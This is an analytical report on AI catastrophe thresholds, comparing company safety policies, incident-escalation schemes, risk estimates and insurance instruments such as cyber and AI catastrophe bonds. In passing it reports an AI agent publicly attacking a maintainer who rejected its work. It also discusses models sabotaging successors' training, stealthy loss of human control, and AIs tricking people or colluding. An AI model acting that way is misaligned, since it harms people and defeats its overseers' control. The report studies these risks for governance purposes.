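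The research threshold clearly became harder to reach. Let *r* be the current rate of progress, *b* the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help, and *f* the fastest sustained rate it has seen without that help. In April the test for pace was

*r* ≥ 2*b*

and in July it became

*r* ≥ 2 × max(*b*, *f*)

Suppose a shortage of computing power has reduced *b* to 5 on some scale, *f* is 8, and AI tools have raised *r* to 12. Because *r* is more than twice *b*, it would have passed the April test. The July test requires 16, which is twice *f*, so *r* would fall short. The change fits Anthropic's aim of catching only a runaway acceleration.

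But a company whose researchers already depend heavily on AI might want a warning before progress gets that fast. Anthropic suggests it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding responses.

Anthropic has at least made these changes easy to find. Its board has to approve each one after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, and Anthropic publishes a log of the changes with its reasons. Critics can compare the versions line by line, whereas the investors in Mariah Re complained that PCS had altered a storm bulletin without its usual notice.

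### Google's lower tier

On April 17, 2026, Google added "tracked capability levels" for significant harm to its policy, below the existing levels for severe harm, so that the policy applies earlier. A model that reaches one gets a risk assessment and safeguards in proportion to the smaller danger. This works somewhat like the sliding scale in a catastrophe bond. Because less depends on a single yes-or-no decision, there is less pressure to decide it a particular way.

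The main weakness is the unclear boundary between the tiers. The new level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons differs from the upper level only in using the word "significant" instead of "severe", and Google does not explain how to distinguish them. The second new level covers models that are stealthy and aware enough of their situation that Google can't rule out a significant loss of human control. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls this definition "notably vague" and finds it unclear which tests would decide whether a model meets it.

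The reviewer thinks the update is an improvement overall, partly because Google also raised its standard for protecting models from theft. But Google had not specified who could block a release or what would happen if its teams disagreed. It also published this version without a press release, unlike earlier ones.

### Checks on Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's new policy depends heavily on its risk reports, so their quality matters more than it did when crossing a threshold triggered fixed requirements. In October 2026, METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewed section covers models with enough access and independence to sabotage important work, for example by interfering with the training of their successors.

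Such a review could catch a report that misleads readers by omission. But the policy requires one only in narrow circumstances. When Anthropic announced the policy in February, it said its models did not yet require a review, though it was running trials. Anthropic also promises to commission a yearly outside check of whether it followed its main procedures, but the check does not cover whether its conclusions about risk were right.

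In July Anthropic narrowed the group of employees entitled to see the complete reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. It cited the sensitivity of some of the information and the company's growth. Other staff with regular clearance still get a version with little removed, but fewer employees can now notice a misleading omission.

### Author, measurer and judge

In a contract dispute, different parties usually write the rule, supply the measurements and settle disagreements. An AI company does nearly all of this itself:

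| Task | Mariah Re bond | AI company's safety policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing the terms | The sponsor and the bond's issuer | The company |
| Supplying the measurements | PCS | Mostly the company, with some outside testers |
| Applying the threshold | AIR Worldwide | The company's leadership |
| Settling a dispute | A court | Nobody outside the company |
| Changing the terms | The parties to the contracts | The company |

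In the World Trade Center case, courts eventually ruled on what "occurrence" meant for each insurer, but nobody has given a binding interpretation of "in conjunction with" or "all severity levels". OpenAI's critics had no contract with the company, so they could only appeal to the press, and OpenAI could decline to reply.

A company has some reason to be strict with itself, because it wants customers and governments to trust it and would suffer badly if a model it had cleared caused a disaster. Anthropic and OpenAI have both taken expensive precautions without waiting for proof. But no company has declared that a model had crossed a threshold when the only adequate response was a long pause in work. Anthropic changed its policy before that could happen, and OpenAI declared Astra Critical only when it believed its safeguards were good enough to release the model.

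## Tests, surveys and estimates of AI thresholds

Few AI models have reached a threshold, so researchers have looked for other evidence of how well thresholds work. They have applied reporting rules to past AI incidents, asked experts what they want from thresholds, and estimated AI risk in numbers, as catastrophe modellers do for hurricanes.

### Ten incidents and eight questions

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. It asks eight questions in order:

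1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does a legal exclusion apply, such as one for military systems?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model, or did a developer lose control of one?
4. Does the incident share a cause with other recent incidents? If so, officials assess them together.
5. Has it done a recognised kind of harm, at one of the top two levels of severity?
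6. Does containing it require help from other countries?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

A yes to question 3 means immediate escalation, even if nobody has been hurt. Severe harm that spreads across borders also means escalation. Less serious warning signs lead to an alert, and officials discard the rest. Gomez and colleagues applied the procedure to ten incidents:

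| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Cyber-espionage by hackers linked to China; sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian influence campaigns; Russian propaganda planted in AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an AI agent's public attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
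| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India; the Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

Gomez and colleagues wrote the questions, chose the incidents and judged the answers, so the results are weak evidence of how well the procedure would work when other people use it. They acknowledge that other assessors might disagree on some incidents. The incidents were also all fairly notable, so the results don't show how many false alarms the procedure would raise in ordinary use.

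Two of the five escalations are hard to reconcile with the procedure's rules. Question 5 requires at least level 4 for severity, but neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category. Both scored level 3 in several categories, and the procedure has no way to combine scores across categories. Gomez and colleagues escalated them anyway because they judged the combined harm to be severe. Escalating them seems right, but a stricter official could have followed the same rules and stopped at level 3.

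The ricin plot points to a problem with the order of the questions. Under question 3, help with such a weapon counts as an emergency, but an incident reaches question 3 only if it passes question 1, and nobody had confirmed that the plotters used AI. By contrast, countries have to report a single case of smallpox to WHO even if nobody yet knows where it came from.

### Four ways to miss an incident

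Gomez and colleagues draw on this exercise and their reading of current laws to identify four features that make reporting rules miss serious incidents. They did not report testing the ten incidents against the EU's or California's rules, so their criticisms of those laws are based on the laws' wording.

Many rules apply only after harm is confirmed. Under California's SB 53, for example, the theft of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to injury or death. A developer can see that someone has stolen its model but probably can't see what the thief does with it. Question 3 is meant to fix this and copies WHO's list of diseases that countries must always report.

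Most AI rules also assess each incident separately. At the peak, Grok's users made about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, but one image assessed alone might reach only level 2 or 3. Question 4 addresses this with a rule from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires financial companies to combine related computer failures and attacks that have the same root cause.

DORA's approach would help define "a single incident" in AI policies and laws, but the definition would then depend on what counts as a root cause. Gomez and colleagues allow a shared capability to count, which on a broad reading could make every crime committed with one model part of the same incident. They limit this with time windows, much as reinsurers do with the hours clause.

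Other thresholds are hard to apply or leave large gaps. The EU's AI Act counts some violations of fundamental rights as serious incidents, but a developer would first have to work out which of its data could reveal one. California's figures are much clearer, but so high that a breach causing psychological harm to thousands of people could fall below them. DORA instead uses several moderate figures, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and €100,000 in costs.

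Finally, some harms are ongoing and never form a distinct event. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. These users are always present and live in many countries, so a rule based on events would trigger either permanently or never.

Banks have a similar problem with fraud, which never stops, so they measure its usual level and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England also requires financial companies to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. Gomez and colleagues propose the same approach for AI, with a trigger based on an unusual change in the rate or severity of harm. Companies would first have to agree on what to count, since OpenAI and Anthropic measure different things.

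Suppose regulators set the tolerance for ChatGPT at 0.08% of users. With the same number of users, it would be reached at about 570,000 people. But if the number of users doubled and the rate stayed at 0.07%, a million people would show these signs without exceeding the tolerance, so regulators would also need a limit on the total. A tolerance based on past levels also treats the existing harm as normal, which is easier to defend for a bank's fraud losses than for suicidal thoughts.

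### What experts want from thresholds

The OECD surveyed experts on AI thresholds in September and October 2024, before either Anthropic or OpenAI had applied its stronger safeguards to a model. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 166 of the 379 people invited took part, and 116 finished. Most of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

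| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies should examine a system further if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges | 0.62 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict decision, such as no release | 0.00 |
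| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts therefore wanted risk thresholds to influence decisions but were unconvinced that thresholds should determine them. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to unreliable risk estimates. Respondents also worried that companies would play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). The current system, in which companies write and apply their own thresholds, is close to the option respondents liked least.

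The experts were more willing to support a pause when a model crossed a capability threshold and the company had no adequate safeguards (0.83). They supported it even more strongly for "red lines", meaning capabilities that would be unacceptable no matter what safeguards were in place (1.27).

Respondents from private companies differed from the others on some important points. They gave an average score of 0.5 to the idea that companies should tell an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, compared with 1.33 from everyone else. They were also close to neutral (−0.08) on basing capability thresholds on an acceptable level of risk, which the others mildly supported (0.70).

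A parallel public consultation drew 45 participants. Twenty-six said regulators should combine limits on training compute with other kinds of threshold. Thirteen discussed risk thresholds, though one objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

The survey is better evidence of what experts dislike than of whether they want thresholds. Schuett and colleagues did not directly ask whether thresholds are a good way to govern AI, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied this. An average of zero can also result from a split between respondents who agree and those who disagree.

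### Risk limits in nuclear power and aviation

Some regulators set stricter limits on the probability of deadlier accidents. A frequency-fatality curve shows how the limit changes with the number of deaths. Koessler and colleagues give the Dutch nuclear limit as an example. For an accident that kills 10 × *N* people, the highest acceptable probability is

10⁻⁵ ÷ *N*² per year

For 100 deaths, *N* is 10, so the limit is 10⁻⁵ ÷ 100, or one in 10 million a year. On a chart where each step is a multiple of the last, the limit forms a straight line:

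```
Highest acceptable
chance per year

1 in 100,000      | *
1 in 1 million    |      *
1 in 10 million   |           *
1 in 100 million  |                *
1 in 1 billion    |                     *
                  +------------------------
                    10       100      1,000
                     Deaths in one accident
```

Only risks below the line are acceptable. An accident that kills ten times as many people has to be 100 times less likely, because Dutch regulators are especially averse to large accidents. A limit based only on the average number of deaths would require it to be only ten times less likely. California's SB 53 uses a figure of 50 deaths but sets no probability. The Dutch limit for an accident of that size would be one in 2.5 million a year.

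Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, but the limits still vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. British rules on transporting dangerous substances were at the lenient end, and Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels were at the strict end. An AI regulator that copied other industries would still have to choose among limits that differ by a factor of 100,000.

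The regulator would also have to decide which risks to add together. US rules for rocket launches used to limit the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast to 30 in a million each. The government later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same overall. In AI, separate limits for many kinds of attack or many companies could add up to a large total risk.

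Koessler and colleagues want AI companies to use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, much as US nuclear regulators use their safety goals to help decide what equipment a plant needs.

Their main reason for this indirect approach is that AI risk estimates are unreliable, partly because companies know what their models can do but governments know more about who might misuse them. A company also has a strong incentive to produce a low estimate if that estimate determines whether it can release a product. The incentive is weaker, but still present, when the estimate only helps set a threshold for later models.

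This approach makes the most of poor estimates but doesn't remove their errors. If a company underestimates the risk from a capability by a factor of 100, it will set the capability threshold too high, and accurate tests of its models won't reveal the mistake. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk estimates to inform capability thresholds, but not to fully determine them, at least until the estimates improve.

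### Estimating the harm from cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, made one of the most detailed attempts to estimate AI risk in numbers. The project, led by the research organisation SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of attack. For each kind,

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

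They estimated each factor without AI, then with the best AI of late 2025, and then with a future AI that could pass every task in two hacking tests. The formula multiplies the factors, so an analyst who overestimates all four by 50% will get a total about five times too high.

Nine security experts each gave 50 estimates of the factors for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. To cover the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security experts. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When multiplied together, the human estimates sometimes implied an increase in risk more than ten times as large as the simulated estimates did.

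Current AI increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two it appeared to reduce harm, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder a skilled attacker. They also gave much narrower ranges than the original data, which removed some of the rare, very large losses and lowered the average. The reduction caused by these narrower ranges comes from the method and is not evidence that AI makes these attacks less harmful.

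Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They hope publishing the numbers will help experts pinpoint their disagreements, which is harder with words such as "severe".

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimated that giving the public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the harm from cyberattacks. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their result is proportional to that figure, so it ranges from about $14 billion to $136 billion across the interval.

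Even the bottom of that range is far above $1 billion, the reference figure they took from SB 53, so they are much more confident that public access would exceed it than they are in the $67.9 billion estimate. The range reflects only the uncertainty about existing cybercrime. Many of the other inputs were their own assumptions, and they did not count any benefits of AI for defence.

The comparison with $1 billion is a larger problem, because California's figure applies to one incident, whereas Anterola and colleagues added up a year of attacks around the world, most of them small. They acknowledge the mismatch and treat the figure only as a rough guide. But if cybercrime already costs $500 billion, any product that increased that cost by 0.2%, as a popular messaging app might well do, would reach the $1 billion threshold.

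Uncertainty about the cost of cybercrime matters more when access is restricted. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a company would have to reduce criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what it would be with public release. The limit would be 7.4% if cybercrime costs $100 billion and 0.74% if it costs $1 trillion. A company that reduced access to 2% would therefore keep the added harm below $1 billion on the lowest estimate but not on the other two.

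Anterola and colleagues would require stronger safeguards once a model completes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, rather than basing the threshold on the dollar estimate. Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two, while several earlier models never did. They would fix the number of attempts and the computing budget in advance, because models get further with more computing power. Luck would still affect the result, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a numerical threshold for biological weapons.

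### Estimating the risk of an epidemic

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records about human-caused epidemics, whether accidental or deliberate. The median expert put the risk of one that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems.

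Most of the experts didn't expect that to happen until after 2030. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, OpenAI's o3 had already matched such a team by April 2025.

Forecasters then made the opposite mistake about practical work. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Some could use AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 experts and forecasters to predict the results:

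| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three tasks with the internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Completed all three tasks with AI as well | 27% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant. The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, with medians of 30% and 40%, though there were only 17 of them. Together, the two studies suggest that experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test and overestimated how much it would help novices in the lab. Capability thresholds for biology depend on correctly judging how AI's test performance relates to the practical help it gives.

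Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

Experts in the earlier study had said that the risk would rise to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI had done so before the second survey began, yet the median in that survey was still 0.3%. The surveys had different participants and slightly different questions, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. But it is a reason not to base a capability threshold only on experts' predictions of how much a test result would change their risk estimates.

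### Whether the estimates can govern a decision

| Estimate | Central figure | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Human-caused outbreak in 2028 | 0.3% | 0.005% to 1% (middle half of answers) |
| Yearly cost of cybercrime without AI | $500 billion | $100 billion to $1 trillion (90% confidence interval) |
| Added harm from AI-assisted ransomware | Depends on who estimates it | Human and simulated experts sometimes differ more than tenfold |

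An uncertain estimate can still settle a decision if every plausible value leads to the same choice. If regulators would accept a 0.1% yearly risk of a major outbreak, the experts' median answer is three times the limit, while at least a quarter of the answers are a twentieth of it or less. The decision would then depend on which experts the regulators asked. The 0.5% standard that European insurers use for their capital also falls within the range of the experts' answers.

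A much stricter limit would avoid this problem because the answer would be clear, but it would probably also forbid a good deal of ordinary biological research. Extended to 100,000 deaths, the Dutch nuclear curve allows a probability of one in 10 trillion a year. Someone who put the risk of an outbreak at 0.005%, and thought AI was responsible for only a millionth of it, would still find AI 500 times over the limit.

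Current estimates are therefore too far apart to be a basis for deciding whether a company can release a model, at least for any limit that regulators are likely to choose. They are more useful for comparing safeguards. In Williams and colleagues' study, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and DNA suppliers had to screen their customers and orders. Even if both figures are ten times too high, the safeguards would still remove about two-thirds of the risk.

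Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares AI models' estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%, while the models' ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models probably agree partly because they learned from much of the same text, so a regulator who asked them could get a narrower range without getting a more accurate estimate.

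Better evidence may be a more honest way to narrow the range of estimates. After forecasters saw the results of the laboratory trial and one another's predictions, their estimates of outbreak risk moved closer together, though probably in part because people moved towards the group. The median fell slightly to 0.2%. The forecasters also said in advance how a future trial would change their estimates. If it showed that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. That rise is far smaller than the initial spread of their estimates.

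## Cyber insurance and proposals to insure AI catastrophes

Insurers have to price cyberattack cover even though nobody can reliably estimate the worst losses. Their experience is the closest test of how catastrophe thresholds work for the kind of harm AI might do. Cyberattacks spread through software, so one flaw in a popular program can expose thousands of companies on the same day, and attackers adapt when companies improve their defences.

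Global premiums for cyber insurance grew from less than $1.5 billion in 2013 to about $15 billion in 2023, according to *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets* (Pain, 2024). Insurers pass about half of those premiums on to reinsurers, compared with 10% to 15% in property and liability insurance, evidently because they don't want to keep much of the extreme risk themselves.

### Who was behind the attack

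In 2022 Lloyd's of London, a market of separate insurers, told its members to exclude state-backed attacks from their cyber policies. A cyberwar could produce more claims at once than those insurers could pay.

Edward Lewis, a lawyer who has worked on alternatives to the exclusion, sees two problems with it. The first is that disputes over attribution, meaning who carried out an attack, can last much longer than the days or weeks within which small businesses need money (Lewis 2025, *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre*). The second is that the exclusion equates war with large-scale damage, even though a criminal gang can shut down thousands of companies and a government can break into just one. Computer Weekly's *Cyber Monitoring Centre develops hurricane scale to count cost of cyber attacks* reports that it was also unclear whether governments or insurers would decide what counted as an act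 of war.

The exclusion could matter a great deal to some policyholders. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in June 2026 that states were behind three-quarters of the attacks on the country's critical infrastructure (Poireault, 2026, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns*). But that is a share of attacks, not of losses, and most cyber policies already exclude attacks on critical national infrastructure.

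Insurers have since written many versions of the exclusion. Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025) includes separate wordings from the insurer AIG and the broker Marsh. Another insurer, CFC (2022), defined "cyber war", set a high threshold for it, and promised to keep covering "collateral damage", which is valuable because malicious software often spreads far beyond its target. But even with a better definition of cyber war, someone must still establish who launched the attack. The US terrorism insurance programme also depends on a judgment about motive, so Congress named an official to make it.

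### A severity scale for cyberattacks

Lewis and a team of lawyers, working with CFC, proposed measuring the size of an attack instead of identifying the attacker. The British insurance industry acted on their idea by setting up a non-profit, the Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC), which began publishing ratings in 2025. A committee of outside experts rates each event from 1 to 5. Its chair is Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the National Cyber Security Centre. Insurers can pay membership fees but have no say in the ratings.

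The committee looks at the total financial loss in Britain and the number of organisations that lost at least £1,000. A Category 5 event costs more than £5 billion and affects more than 136,000 organisations, according to IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025). The Independent reports that the CMC considers events that could cost more than £100 million and affect several organisations.

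Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks* reports that the CMC's total includes lost business, ransom payments, the cost of restoring data and losses further down the supply chain. The total excludes fines, legal liability and effects on individuals, partly because nobody knows those figures soon after an attack.

In a trial run, the CMC put a 2024 attack on Synnovis, a laboratory that tests blood for London hospitals, in Category 2. Martin said he would still describe it as one of the most damaging recent attacks on Britain, because it harmed people in ways the financial figure didn't capture. The trial also corrected some false impressions. A 2023 attack on the file transfer service MOVEit exposed the personal data of about 64 million people and made headlines around the world, but it cost the British economy very little.

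### The retail and Jaguar Land Rover attacks

In April 2025, hackers attacked the retailers Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Harrods. The CMC treated the first two attacks as one event because they came close together, involved similar methods and were probably the work of the same group, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event*. The CMC left out the Harrods attack, although the same group claimed it too, because it knew too little about the cause and effects.

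The CMC estimated the combined cost at £270 million to £440 million and put the event in Category 2. Grouping the attacks probably made little difference to the rating, since Marks & Spencer alone expected costs of about £300 million. The CMC's founders wanted to avoid arguments about attribution, but the committee still had to make a judgment about the attacker to decide what counted as one event. That was easier than applying the Lloyd's exclusion, because the committee only had to decide whether the attacks probably had the same source, not whether a government was behind them.

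The attack on Jaguar Land Rover that August stopped the carmaker's production for weeks. The CMC estimated the cost at £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and found that the attack had affected more than 5,000 organisations (Wells, 2025, *Jaguar Land Rover attack most economically damaging cyber event to hit UK*). The CMC put the attack in Category 3. The company was unable to comment, so a team of four to six people spent over a month working from public data and interviews with suppliers (Computer Weekly, *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre plans expansion in US*).

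Ilia Kolochenko, who runs a security company, thinks the true cost may be far higher because rivals could exploit stolen trade secrets for years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. Even so, the rating is fairly robust. Category 3 covers losses from £1 billion to £5 billion, according to NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025), so the true cost would have to be more than 2.5 times the CMC's central estimate to exceed the category's upper limit.

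The CMC aims to publish ratings within 30 days, though it did not promise to meet that target in its first year. Both ratings took about eight weeks. That is a long wait for a business that needs cash, but much shorter than the wait for PCS's final figure for Hurricane Katrina.

Insurers could use the ratings to replace some of their exclusions. A policy might cover everything up to Category 4, for example, or a reinsurance contract might start to pay at Category 3. *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* (Leiserson, 2025) suggests that governments could use the ratings as triggers too. The United States already has a fund for serious cyber incidents, but has never spent any of it, partly because officials find its criteria hard to assess. The CMC plans to begin rating American events in 2027.

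A trigger based on the ratings would have its own basis risk, since a business with £50,000 of losses could lose its cover because of how many other businesses the same attack had hit. An attack with a high rating can also lead to only modest insurance claims. Many of the losses from the Jaguar Land Rover attack fell on suppliers whose main customer had stopped buying, and suppliers' policies often don't cover such losses.

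### Cyber catastrophe bonds

Pain lists seven cyber catastrophe bonds that insurers and reinsurers issued between November 2023 and September 2024. By trigger, they divide as follows:

| Trigger | Bonds | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | 5 | $735 million | 92% |
| Industry loss | 1 | $50 million | 6% |
| Parametric | 1 | $13.75 million | 2% |

Sponsors of cyber bonds prefer indemnity triggers even more strongly than sponsors in the wider market. The main reason may be that the wording of cyber policies varies so much that an industry index would match one insurer's claims poorly. All the indemnity cyber bonds pay per occurrence, and most start to pay only when one event costs the sponsor at least $500 million.

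The first cyber bonds paid investors an average of more than eight times the expected loss, about twice the multiple for meteorite strikes and volcanic eruptions, which are also hard to model. Pain attributes part of the difference to the risk's novelty, which should fade as investors get used to it. Three of the first four bonds later traded above face value, though few investors were trading them.

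### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. It was the first serious test of the new bonds. Most of them could cover accidents as well as attacks, but Artemis' *CrowdStrike outage* reports that several investors had assumed only a malicious attack could cost them money. When Artemis polled its readers, 55% thought the outage might threaten the bonds but wanted more information.

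PCS designated the outage a cyber catastrophe on July 30, which meant it expected insured losses above $250 million, according to Artemis' *Cyber catastrophe bond news*. Outside estimates of those losses ranged from $400 million to $1.5 billion. The total damage was about $15 billion, according to Digital Watch's *Financial Times*, so insurers paid for roughly a tenth at most. Cyber policies typically cover lost business only after a disruption has lasted 8 to 12 hours, and many companies had no suitable cover.

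The insurer Beazley had sponsored two of the bonds, which would reportedly start to pay if one event cost it $500 million. After Beazley confirmed that its profit forecast hadn't changed, Artemis concluded there was no chance of a payout. The bonds worked as intended, but Beazley's losses were so far below the attachment point that nobody had to settle how the contract defined an event.

The parametric cover had a different problem. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, told Dyson (2024) that its policies wouldn't pay because the failure happened at a security company, not a cloud provider. The distinction made no practical difference to a customer whose computers had stopped working. Parametrix said it was working on broader cover. People who design parametric triggers for hurricanes know roughly how the next hurricane will do its damage, but the next big software failure may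 come from a type of company that nobody thought to include in the policy.

### How insurers treat AI losses

Insurers have begun to exclude some AI losses as well. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest one removes coverage for injury or damage arising from generative AI from a business's general liability policy. Thousands of businesses may rely on the same model, so one fault could lead to claims from many of them at once, as a faulty software update did in 2024.

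AI exclusions bring back the attribution problem. An insurer has to establish whether a loss arose from AI, much as the Lloyd's exclusion requires it to establish who carried out an attack. If an engineer asks a chatbot to check a calculation, changes half of the answer and then builds a faulty staircase, the insurer and the policyholder could each make a reasonable case about whether the exclusion applies.

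Better estimates of linked losses might make insurers more willing to offer cover. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose copying an exercise from the US terrorism insurance programme. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers how much it would cost them. Most have to reply. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a cargo plane over several data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider at about the same time. Service returns within 168 hours. An earlier scenario, involving nuclear power plants, produced an estimate of more than $240 billion.

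Carpenter and colleagues want the government to write similar scenarios for AI catastrophes. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year, so the idea would be worth trying even if the estimates were poor. An insurer might learn, for example, that half its customers depended on the same model. The exercise is less useful for setting prices, because insurers estimate the cost of an event but not its probability. Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that an AI catastrophe could set off others and become much larger than a typical terrorist attack.

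### AI catastrophe bonds

In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Reti and Weil propose that AI developers sponsor catastrophe bonds themselves to cover the damage from AI disasters. Governments could require a minimum amount of cover as a condition of a developer's licence.

Reti and Weil suggest three possible triggers:

| Trigger | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Damages awarded by a court | Accurate | Victims and investors might wait years |
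| A measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources | Fast | Hard to know which events reliably indicate a catastrophe |
| Total AI losses across the industry | No need to establish which developer was responsible | Careful developers share the cost of careless ones |

They think the first bonds may combine these. After a measurable event, the money could move into a separate account, and a court would then decide whether to release it. This would keep the money safe during a lawsuit, but victims would still have to wait for the court. The World Bank's pandemic insurance, with its six conditions, also involved a wait for payment.

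Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that rewarded safety by depending on its score in a Catastrophic Risk Index, which independent assessors would compile. If two developers each bought $100 million of cover, and the safer one paid 10% a year while the other paid 14%, the safer one would save $4 million a year. Reti and Weil note that leading developers already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance, so that saving probably wouldn't change their plans. Publishing the scores might have more effect, because customers and regulators would see them.

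Reti and Weil calculate the yearly coupon from the expected loss *e* and a risk multiple *m*:

coupon = *e* + *m* × *e*

They assume an expected loss of 2% a year and a multiple of 4 to 6, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the total of $50 million would support

$50 million ÷ 0.14 ≈ $357 million to $50 million ÷ 0.10 = $500 million

of collateral, which they round to a range of $350 million to $500 million. The 2% is their own estimate, and the result depends heavily on it:

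| Expected loss per year | Coupon | Collateral that $50 million a year would support |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% to 7% | $714 million to $1 billion |
| 2% | 10% to 14% | $357 million to $500 million |
| 4% | 20% to 28% | $179 million to $250 million |

Their coupon is five to seven times the expected loss, a lower multiple than investors received on the first cyber bonds. That seems optimistic, because AI has an even shorter record of losses than cybercrime. At eight times the expected loss, the coupon would be 16% and the collateral about $310 million.

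The bonds would also be small compared with the disasters they are meant to cover. Even $500 million, shared among five developers, is half the $1 billion in damage that California's SB 53 uses as its threshold for catastrophe. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, enough to cover an attack somewhat larger than the one on Jaguar Land Rover.

### Objections to the bonds

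Readers of AI Frontiers thought the proposal was vague about triggers. One asked how a contract should treat money that an AI controls in a bank account under a person's name. The reader also asked what would happen if an AI tricked someone into helping it, or if models from several developers worked together. The bond's terms would have to settle these questions before anyone could buy it, and the World Trade Center case shows what can happen when the parties leave such questions until later.

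An industry-wide trigger removes the need to identify the responsible developer, but somebody still has to decide which losses AI caused. PCS can add up the claims from a storm because everyone agrees that there was a storm. After a cyberattack, investigators may never learn whether the hackers used an AI model, let alone whether they would have failed without it. The bond could instead pay for any large enough cyberattack, whether or not AI was involved. That trigger would be much easier to apply, but the developers would then be buying ordinary cyber insurance for the whole economy.

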